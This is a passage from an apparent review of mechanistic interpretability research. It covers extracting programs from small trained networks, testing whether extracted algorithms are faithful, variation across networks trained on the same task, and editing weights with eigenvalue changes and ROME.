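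**Training.** MIPS searches for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains five networks at each size and accepts a size only if one of them gets a whole batch of 65,536 test examples right. A hidden state of one number was enough for 16 of the benchmark tasks. To output the number from k steps back, the network needed a hidden state of k + 1 numbers, one for the current input and one for each of the k before it.

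**Simplification.** MIPS can transform the hidden state without changing the outputs, so it searches for a transformation that gives the weights as many zeros and whole numbers as possible. Where the update is linear, it first tries to separate the hidden state into coordinates that don't affect each other. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

This simplification stage makes the code much easier to understand. For a network that adds up the last five inputs, the unsimplified program has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. The simplified program gives the same answers, but all five variables start at 0, each takes the previous value of the one before it, and the output is their sum.

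To find the network's variables, MIPS records the hidden states on many inputs and looks for clusters. If the clusters form a regular grid, it treats them as whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite them as 0.2 + 1.5k, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The grid has a gap at 3 because that number never occurred in the data.

If the number of clusters is a power of two, the network may instead be storing bits. MIPS then tries every way to label the clusters with bit strings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 labellings and three allow 40,320, but four allow about 2 × 10¹³. This growth may be one reason MIPS failed on the parity of the last four bits, although it succeeded on the last three.

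**Fitting formulas.** The network's update is now a table that gives the next whole numbers or bits for each state and input. For bits, MIPS writes several correct logical formulas and keeps the shortest. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first and then searches through more complicated ones. It puts the results into a Python loop. Here is the core of the program it extracted for adding two binary numbers, with the variables renamed:

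```
carry = 0
for x, y in zip(first, second):
    digit = carry ^ x ^ y
    carry = carry + x + y > 1
```

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program adds and carries as children learn to, but in binary. The network's hidden states had formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which testing alone could not establish. The proof is about the code, so it covers the network only as far as the two match.

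### The benchmark and what MIPS could not extract

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model when they ran the test in January 2024. They gave GPT-4 Turbo example inputs and outputs and three attempts at writing a program. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Only MIPS solved 13 of the tasks, only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11, and neither solved 19.

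This comparison with GPT-4 Turbo was meant to test whether a method that learns from examples alone, without any human code, could solve tasks that a language model couldn't. It wasn't meant to show that MIPS was the better programmer. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that their recurrent networks could learn perfectly, and they point out that language models can write many programs that MIPS could never produce. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since far more capable models have replaced GPT-4 Turbo.

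The failures are more relevant here, because in every one of them a network had learned the task but MIPS couldn't recover a correct program from it. They had two main causes:

- **Noise.** In some networks, the clusters were slightly irregular, so a few entries in the table were wrong. A person could look past these and guess the rule, but MIPS needs a formula that fits the whole table.
- **Continuous variables.** MIPS assumes that the network has a limited number of distinct states. The networks that found the most common number in a list used continuous quantities instead, and MIPS failed on all of them.

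Small changes to a task could also make MIPS fail. It extracted a program for binary addition but not for addition in bases 3 to 7, and for running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

### RASP, a language for transformers

A recurrent network's update translates naturally into a loop. For transformers, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed a different kind of program. Their language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), works on whole sequences at once, and its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer:

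| RASP | What it does | Part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| tokens, indices | Give the symbol and the position number at each position | Input encoding |
| Elementwise operations | Combine values at the same position, for example by adding them | MLP |
| select | Specifies which positions each position reads from | Attention pattern |
| aggregate | Averages a value over the selected positions | Output of an attention head |

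Suppose every position selects itself and all earlier positions. Aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 then gives 10, 15 and 20. A further operation, selector_width, counts how many positions each position has selected. Parity takes three lines:

```
ones = select(tokens, "1", ==)
count = selector_width(ones)
parity = count % 2
```

On the string 1101, every position selects the first, second and fourth positions, so the count is 3 and the parity is 1. The program counts the 1s rather than toggling a bit at each 1. RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

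A RASP program also gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads that a transformer needs for the task. But it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Chiang and Cholak, for example, could build a transformer for parity but not train one. RASP also puts no real limits on elementwise operations, so "% 2" is a single step however large the count is, whereas an MLP would have to learn to compute it.

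*Tracr*, covered in a later section, compiles RASP programs into weights. Turning trained weights into a program is harder, since there may be no short program that matches them. Researchers have either trained transformers designed to be easy to read as programs or tried to decompile ordinary ones.

### Transformers built to be read

Friedman, Wettig and Chen took the first approach in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), their method restricts training to weights that correspond to valid RASP programs. Each variable can take only a limited set of values, and each attention head reads from one position instead of averaging over many. After training, a fixed procedure translates the network into code.

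Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extend this idea to ordinary numbers with an architecture called the Discrete Transformer. They wanted short formulas like the ones MIPS extracts, which superposition makes hard to find in a normal transformer. In the Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers instead of a vector that every layer adds to. Each component appends its result to the list, so no result overwrites or blends with an earlier one.

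The components are equally restricted. An attention head selects one earlier position and copies a number from it unchanged. An MLP consists of several tiny networks, each normally taking two numbers from the list and producing one. The output is a weighted sum of everything on the list.

Picking one item from a list is an all-or-nothing choice, and gradient training needs choices that it can adjust gradually. The Discrete Transformer therefore starts by taking a weighted mixture of all the options and slowly sharpens it. A setting called the temperature controls how sharp the mixture is. In a simplified version with two options that score 2 and 1, the weights are

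| Temperature | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training. They also add random noise, so that the network tries different options, and gradually switch to a rule that can set weights to exactly zero. The networks generally learned the task while still using mixtures, and settled on definite choices a little later.

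Extraction then goes as follows:

1. For each attention head, test whether it fits one of two patterns. It may always read from a fixed number of positions back, or it may read the largest or smallest value within a recent window.
2. For each tiny MLP, record its inputs and outputs and search for a formula that matches them. This is fairly easy, because the formula usually has only two inputs.
3. Start from the output and discard any number on the list whose output weight is close to zero. Replace each remaining number with the rule that produced it, then do the same for the numbers in that rule, until only the original inputs are left.

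Some heads fit neither pattern. On the benchmark, these heads had no effect on the answer, usually because no later component read their output.

In one example, the network has to output the parity of the last two bits. Write x for the current bit and p for the previous one. Two heads both learned to fetch p, and an MLP learned

m = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

After combining the two copies of p, the output is −0.56m + 0.17x + 0.17p. Multiplying this out gives about 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01, which is very close to x + p − 2xp. That formula gives 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ, so it computes parity exactly, although the decimals in the raw code look arbitrary.

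### Results against MIPS

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by the Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-linear rules | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Continuous quantities | 5 | Not applicable | Typical errors below 0.01 |

The Discrete Transformer and MIPS do about equally well on whole numbers and bits. The only difference is binary addition, where the Discrete Transformer's program is 99% accurate and MIPS's is perfect. The Discrete Transformer can also handle continuous quantities, such as a moving average or the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't.

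The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues took the MIPS results from the original paper instead of rerunning MIPS, and they left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express. Most of the 24 remaining tasks were easy for MIPS too, since it solved 21 of them but only about half of its own benchmark.

Transformers usually do badly at computing the parity of a whole string, but this one learned to do it because, on tasks that require memory, Zhang and colleagues gave the network its earlier outputs as input. It can then compute each new parity from its last answer and the current bit, which is the toggle again, with the output sequence serving as the memory. They note that without such help, a task like this might need more layers for longer inputs.

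### What the restrictions cost

MIPS and the Discrete Transformer produce clean code mainly by controlling which network is trained. MIPS picks the smallest network that works, and the Discrete Transformer allows only operations that are easy to name. Neither method was designed to explain a large network that someone else has already trained.

The restrictions can also determine which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, x and p, the Discrete Transformer normally uses an MLP to compute p + max(0, x − p). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number and copy it. When they hid the two previous outputs that the usual formula needs in a task that simulates a spring, the network learned another equivalent formula based on the output from three steps back.

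Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a scientist can steer the network towards a preferred kind of solution. But if removing one type of component changes the algorithm, the program extracted from a restricted network is weak evidence about what an ordinary, unrestricted transformer does on the same task.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start from small transformers trained in the usual way. They rewrite each network in full as a program in D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP, and then remove as much of the program as they can.

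The rewriting relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the first layer, each position's vector is a token part plus a position part. An attention head's score for a pair of positions depends on the product of their vectors, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term has its own table, calculated directly from the weights. The rows and columns stand for tokens or positions instead of neurons, so a person can read them. For example, if a token-with-token table has large values only on its diagonal, the head attends to earlier copies of the current token.

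Repeating this for every layer gives a program that exactly matches the network, provided the network does not use layer normalization. This step, which is standard in transformers, rescales the activations by an amount that depends on the input, and this prevents the sum from splitting into separate terms. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed rescaling, which works only if the change hardly affects the network's behaviour.

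The program grows rapidly with the number of layers, because every route through the network becomes a separate variable. It has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 for a network with four such layers. Huang and colleagues therefore prune in stages without writing out the full program. They remove parts that have little effect on the output, and replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple standard operations where possible. They count decompilation as a success if the final program matches the network's predictions exactly on at least 90% of inputs.

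Both of those networks had learned to find the most common symbol in a string, and both reduced to the same three-line program. The program calculates what fraction of the string each symbol makes up and uses these fractions as scores.

Another program copies a string in which no symbol repeats. One head stores the preceding symbol at each position. A later head finds the position whose stored symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol there. After writing the "c" in "cat", for example, the network finds the position that follows "c" and writes "a". Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, but here the procedure recovered it automatically.

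The program for brackets nested up to four deep makes an interesting contrast with the circuit that Gao and colleagues found, which failed on long lists because its average shrinks as the text grows. This one also works with averages, but it allows another opening bracket only if

share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

The text has exactly one start marker, so as the text gets longer, the marker's share shrinks at the same rate as the others. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by the length of the text gives the correct rule, that fewer than four brackets are open. The two models did different tasks, but comparing them shows that a small detail of an algorithm can determine whether it works on longer inputs.

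### When decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested whether they still worked on strings of 51 to 150. This turned out to matter a great deal for decompilation:

| | Networks that handled longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Networks that didn't | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
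| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

(The table counts one network for each task.) The pattern supports an existing conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. If a network runs such a program, the same few lines apply to inputs of any length.

When decompilation fails, an auditor can't tell whether the network relies on many special cases or the tool wasn't good enough. Huang and colleagues argue that networks which fail on longer strings probably have no short program to find. But the method also failed on five networks that did generalize, and they acknowledge that it can miss a program that exists, for instance if the network depends on normal rescaling. They also tried matching some of the poorly generalizing networks only on strings of the length used in training. This worked for some but failed for others that did well at that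 length.

This is the best evidence so far that networks trained in the ordinary way can sometimes be turned into clean code. But the networks were tiny, with at most four layers, and each had learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short RASP program, because its training data is too varied. They think such a model might contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they leave that for future work.

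## Testing whether the network runs the extracted algorithm

An extracted program can give the same answers as the network and still take different steps, as the toggle and the counter do on parity. Researchers call a program faithful if it matches the network's internal steps as well as its outputs.

### Why matching outputs is weak evidence

In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They then trained larger networks to imitate its outputs on the 60,000 training images. The imitators' mean squared error was about 0.0001 on those images but about 5 on pictures of clothing. Beiser and colleagues tried to recover the original weights by merging the imitators' redundant neurons, but failed.

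Better inputs solved the problem. The researchers took each image and either added a random amount to every pixel or subtracted a random amount from every pixel. With 180,000 images, including these new ones, they recovered the weights almost exactly. Randomly raising some pixels and lowering others in the same image didn't work, apparently because the changes mostly cancelled out before they reached the hidden neurons.

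So we can learn a lot about a network from its outputs if we choose the inputs well. But Beiser and colleagues knew that the original network had one hidden layer, and their imitators had the same form. An extracted program has a different form from the network, so even if the two agreed on every input, we still wouldn't know whether the network follows the program's steps.

### Predicting the network's mistakes

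Two procedures that agree on ordinary inputs may fail on different unusual inputs, so a correct account of a network should also predict its errors. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long nested lists was a test of this kind.

A simple transformer shows where such predictions come from. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number that is one smaller, and it copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

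If this account is right, some sequences should be harder for the network than others. In a sequence of one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 39, which is only about 53% of the total. With three 30s instead, it would get practically all the attention. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000. If a network's mistakes were mostly on other kinds of sequences, the account would be missing something.

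This is still a test of outputs, however, and two mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

### Removing what should not matter

A researcher can test an account of a network's internals by ablating everything the account treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour survives. In the account of the 151 transformers, the order of the four numbers is irrelevant. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

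The result of removing a component can depend on what replaces it. Zero may be a value the component never produces in normal use, while its average output may preserve most of what it contributes. If the behaviour survives, the remaining parts are enough to produce it, but researchers could still disagree about what those parts compute.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention can help to settle that disagreement, because it changes one variable of the proposed algorithm and checks for a specific new answer. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. The test goes as follows:

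1. Choose a base input, such as (2, 3, 4), and a source input, such as (6, 1, 5). Their sums are 9 and 12.
2. Run the algorithm on the source. This gives s = 7.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but force s to be 7. The answer is now 7 + 4 = 11.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations that seem to hold s.
5. Run the network on the base, paste in the recorded activations at the same place, and let it finish. The hypothesis predicts an output of 11.

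Neither input has 11 as its correct sum, so the network can't get there by simply processing one of them. With these particular numbers, the output also helps to identify what the pasted activations hold:

| What the activations hold | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 9 |
| a only | 13 |
| b only | 7 |
| c only | 10 |
| a + b | 11 |
| b + c | 8 |
| a + c | 14 |
| The whole sum | 12 |

The result from a single pair of inputs could be misleading, so researchers test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

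Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the network had already added a and b at that point. If the activations held the two numbers separately and a later layer added them, swapping both would also give 11. The researcher can check by looking for a part of the activations that changes only a when swapped. If pasting in just that part gives 13, the network is still carrying a separately.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, a standard way to find the directions in a layer that hold a variable. A program rotates the layer's activations, swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates between source and base, and rotates them back. Gradient training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures how often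 they match on new pairs.

### Proofs from an account of the network

Interchange interventions usually test only a sample of inputs. For their four-number task, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that use a network's weights to calculate a proven lower bound on its accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences. They think of such a proof as a worst-case ablation, which replaces the parts of the network that the proposed explanation doesn't cover with the values that would reduce accuracy most, then counts the sequences that the network must still answer correctly.

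| Knowledge used in the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| None: run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| How the network splits into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also, how attention depends on a number's size | 70.2% | 2 million |

The 95.3% proof works because an attention head takes a weighted average. Suppose the network is right whenever the smaller numbers, apart from the last one in the sequence, are all the same. It must then also be right when they are mixed, because the mixed case lies between those simpler ones. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

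A high guaranteed accuracy is evidence for an account of the network only if it comes from a short calculation, which uses the account to skip cases. Running every sequence gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

Short proofs lose accuracy because they find the worst case for each part separately. If the effects of two parts are f(x, y) and g(y, z), then

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min f(x, y) + min g(y, z)

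The two minima on the right may occur at different values of y, which is impossible for a single real input. When g depends mainly on y, moving g's average over z into the first term can reduce this loss. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

More accurate accounts also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Networks that fit this assumption more closely tended to get higher guarantees from calculations of the same length.

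But a low guarantee doesn't mean the account of the network is wrong. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The guarantee has to allow for that worst case, so it became useless even though the simplification was nearly right. Errors can build up over more steps in deeper networks, so this method is a long way from working on a language model.

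### Many accounts of one network

More than one account can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute the exclusive or of two bits. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations. The study also used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for the task. It found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

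The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

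A wrong account can pass unusually easily on these tasks. Exclusive or has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so one will often predict the right output by luck, whereas in the three-number addition each hypothesis in the table predicted a different number. The problem also occurs with larger inputs. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

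Sutter and colleagues raise a deeper objection about the map from activations to variables. Their theorem, mentioned in the first section, assumes among other things that the network solves the task, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that for any given output, some activations in each layer would produce it. A complicated enough map can then work out the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variable, and choose new activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The map is then in effect doing the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

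This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task about names. A text introduces Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone but stops before the recipient's name, which the model has to fill in as "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear.

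With a flexible nonlinear map, this algorithm matched even untrained models perfectly. It also matched fully trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less closely. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect score throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, even though that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A high score from such a map is therefore no evidence that the model runs the algorithm.

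### Four replies

One can restrict the maps to linear ones. In the same 410-million-parameter model, the score from linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own ability, as a measure of what the model has learned should. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps may also add some computation of their own. They would also miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this task, but say they can't justify that preference formally.

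Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, it scored low, but their maps did generalize to new texts with familiar names. An ordinary split into training and test examples is therefore too weak a check. I think the requirement to work on new kinds of input should not be relaxed, because a map that works only for familiar names can't be used to predict what the model does with other names.

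A researcher might also prefer the simplest explanation. Compact proofs make this preference precise, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to score both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. But Méloux and colleagues couldn't use simplicity to narrow the explanations of their networks to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

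Finally, one can accept several descriptions of the same network as valid. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. This is reasonable as long as the descriptions agree in the cases where one plans to use them. Someone who only runs the network may never encounter a case where they disagree, but editing the network can easily create one.

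### Do networks trained on the same task share a mechanism?

If networks trained on the same task learned the same algorithm, an account of it that passed its tests in one network would probably hold in another. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. The networks varied in architecture, activation function, size, regularization and random starting weights.

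The geometry of the hidden states, measured by how well a linear transformation could align the states of two networks, depended heavily on architecture and activation function. By this measure, an untrained network could resemble a trained one more than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. Similar hidden states are therefore poor evidence that two networks share an algorithm.

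The fixed points were much more alike. For the 3-bit flip-flop, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times close to each of its fixed points and recorded which fixed point it moved to. The resulting maps were very similar across architectures. Tamura and Tanaka found less agreement, since many of the expected saddles were missing from their networks. Some of this difference may arise because Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, but these were fewer than 10% of the total. More of it may arise because Tamura and Tanaka's networks were much simpler, with at most ten nonlinear units.

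Networks that share a strategy can still use different numbers of dimensions to carry it out. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, networks without gates stored the total along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1.

Later work found more variety in the learned solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings can find qualitatively different solutions, but that these fall into a few classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* also found several internal structures for the same task and loss, though one group of neurons stayed relatively independent in most training runs. Analysing a single network wouldn't reveal which features were stable across training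 runs.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines what controls this variety in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. It compares how the hidden states moved, how much the weights differed after matching the neurons as well as possible, and how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than those in training.

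| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls |
| Stronger structural regularization | Falls | Falls |

Harder tasks make the networks' dynamics more alike because fewer solutions can meet all the demands. In one task, networks had to compare two pulses separated by a delay. Lengthening the delay made the dynamics and the errors on longer trials more similar across networks, but it also made their weights more different.

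The agreement between networks reflects what training tends to find as well as what the task requires. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalizes each for activity that resembles that of earlier networks. The later networks solved the same standard tasks without using fixed-point attractors or slow regions to store information. Some did better on difficult inputs unlike those in training.

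*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows how such a solution can work. A linear network receives a pulse and must output the pulse's size after a delay. Its output at other times doesn't matter, so many sets of weights solve the task. If the weights have to be small, the best solution stores the value along one direction, where it hardly decays. Gradient training from small starting weights also finds this solution. If the network's activity has to stay low instead, the value passes through a chain of many directions and grows as the time for the answer approaches.

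In the low-activity networks, small signals early in the chain influenced the output more than the directions with the most activity did, because the network later amplified those signals. These networks were also more sensitive to noise, so a designer might want to avoid them.

### Editing an uncertain mechanism

Two accounts of a network can predict the same output for every input but different outputs once someone edits the network. Suppose an engineer doubles the intermediate sum in the three-number adder. On the input (2, 3, 4), the result is 2 × (2 + 3) + 4 = 14 if the network adds a and b first, but 2 + 2 × (3 + 4) = 16 if it adds b and c first. The interchange intervention would have distinguished these two cases before the edit, with an output of 11 or 8.

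An engineer who is unsure which neurons carry the sum needs a different check. If two groups both carry it, changing one may have only part of the intended effect, so the engineer should patch them separately and then together. A successful patch shows that the activations control the answer on the inputs tested, but a permanent change to the weights could still affect other behaviour. The next section discusses how much locating a mechanism helps with editing.

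With a linear map, the engineer gets a direction in the activations and can often use it to calculate a change to the weights. An eight-layer nonlinear map gives no such direction, and the variable it finds may exist only in the map.

Weights vary between networks even when the dynamics match, so an engineer can't copy an edit directly from one network to another. The description of the mechanism may carry over, but the engineer has to find its directions again in the new network and recalculate the change. A gated network may need changes to many directions where an ungated one needed a change to only one.

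An advantage of compact proofs is that Gross and colleagues' general argument holds for any weights in the same architecture, so an engineer could rerun the calculation after an edit and get a new guarantee. If the edit changes the network's intended task, the engineer would first have to adapt the proof.

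## Editing a learned algorithm in the weights

Activation patching changes a network for a single run, whereas a weight edit is permanent and applies to every later input, including inputs unrelated to its purpose. Adding the same vector to a layer's activations on every run is equivalent to a weight edit, because adding that vector to the layer's biases (the constants it adds to its weighted sums) has the same effect.

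An editor may want to change a fact or a procedure. A fact is a single association, such as Paris being in France, and editing it should affect only questions about that association. A procedure applies to many inputs. For example, making the parity network flip its bit on 0s instead of 1s should change the answer on every string of odd length. Most editing methods for language models are designed for facts. The simplest edit to a procedure needs only a small recurrent network and some algebra.

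### Changing one eigenvalue

Take a linear network with the update h → Wh. Changing an eigenvalue λ of W changes how long the network holds a value along the matching direction. Let r be the right eigenvector, with Wr = λr, and l the left eigenvector, with lᵀW = λlᵀ, where lᵀ is l written as a row. Scale them so that l·r = 1. To replace λ with λ′, set

W′ = W + (λ′ − λ) r lᵀ

The matrix r lᵀ has rᵢlⱼ in row i and column j. Multiplying it by a state h gives r(l·h), so the edit measures the amount stored, l·h, and adds a multiple of it along r. For r itself,

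W′r = λr + (λ′ − λ) r (l·r) = λ′r

The edit doesn't change the eigenvalue of any eigenvector s whose eigenvalue μ differs from λ. Since lᵀWs equals both λ(l·s) and μ(l·s), l·s must be zero, so the edit adds nothing to Ws.

For example, let

W = [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]]

Its eigenvalues are 0.9, for states in which the two units are equal, and 0.5, for states in which they are opposite. For the first, r = (1, 1) and l = (½, ½), so every entry of r lᵀ is ½. Raising 0.9 to 1 means adding 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 to every entry:

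W′ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]]

The eigenvalues are now 1 and 0.5. Adding 0.1 to both diagonal entries instead would also give an eigenvalue of 1, but would raise the other to 0.6.

Here is what happens if both units start at 0.4, in the linear network and in one with the update h → tanh(Wh):

| Network | Value after 10 steps | Value after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, original | 0.139 | 0.00001 |
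| Linear, edited | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| tanh, original | 0.118 | 0.00001 |
| tanh, edited | 0.277 | 0.117 |

The edited linear network keeps a stored value without loss, but the edited tanh network still loses it slowly, like the one-unit network with w = 1, because a value m becomes tanh(m), or about m − m³/3, at every step. The edit removed the part of the decay proportional to m and left the cubic part. Even so, after 100 steps the edited network retains more than 10,000 times as much as the original. Raising the eigenvalue above 1 wouldn't help, because the network would then keep only the sign of the value, like the one-unit memory.

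Even in the linear network, the new eigenvalue has to be exactly 1 to hold a stored value steady. At 0.99 the value would halve in about 69 steps, and at 1.01 it would double in about 70. But with an eigenvalue of 1, the network also keeps unintended inputs. If a stray input adds 0.01 to the stored value at every step, the accumulated error grows by 0.01 per step for as long as the network runs. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the error would level off at 0.1.

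In a trained network, the eigenvalues that matter usually belong to the Jacobian at a fixed point h*. For the update h → tanh(Wh + b), the Jacobian is J = DW, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − (hᵢ*)². If r and l are now eigenvectors of J, the changes to make are

ΔW = (λ′ − λ) D⁻¹ r lᵀ and Δb = −ΔW h*

The change to b keeps the fixed point h* where it was, but at any other state h the two changes add up to ΔW(h − h*), which is generally not zero. The sentiment network had about 500 fixed points that all depended on the same weights, so an engineer who calculated an edit at one of them would have to check the rest.

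### Rewriting a fact

A similar formula can change a fact in a language model, even though language models have no single memory direction to adjust. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the encoding of the subject, and then restored individual activations to their original values.

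On average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

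Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The first half of the MLP turns the subject into a vector k, the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into another vector v, the value, which carries information about the subject. The edit then has three steps:

1. Find the key k* for the subject. ROME runs the name through the model after each of 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys.
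2. Find a value v* that would make the model give the new answer. ROME searches for it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after the subject's name and "is a".
3. Calculate the new weights:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)·k*)

Gradient descent finds the target v*, and a formula then gives the new weights Ŵ, so that multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. As in the eigenvalue edit, the change to the weights is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The row determines which inputs the edit responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the output.

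The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions keys usually take. It reduces the edit's effect on keys in common directions. Suppose keys have two coordinates, C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and k* = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1). A key of (1, 0), in the more common direction, receives 20% of the change made to k*, compared with 50% without C. A key of (0, 1) receives 80%, but few keys point that way.

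On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after editing, compared with 22.2% before. Fine-tuning (further training) of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this score alone is little evidence in favour of ROME. Meng and colleagues give more weight to a harder test, which uses false statements that the model would not have seen in training. On that test, other methods either failed on rephrased prompts or spread the change to other subjects, while ROME largely avoided both problems.

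The formula needs only a linear map, so it isn't limited to transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several of the linear maps in Mamba, a language model that carries a hidden state from word to word.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

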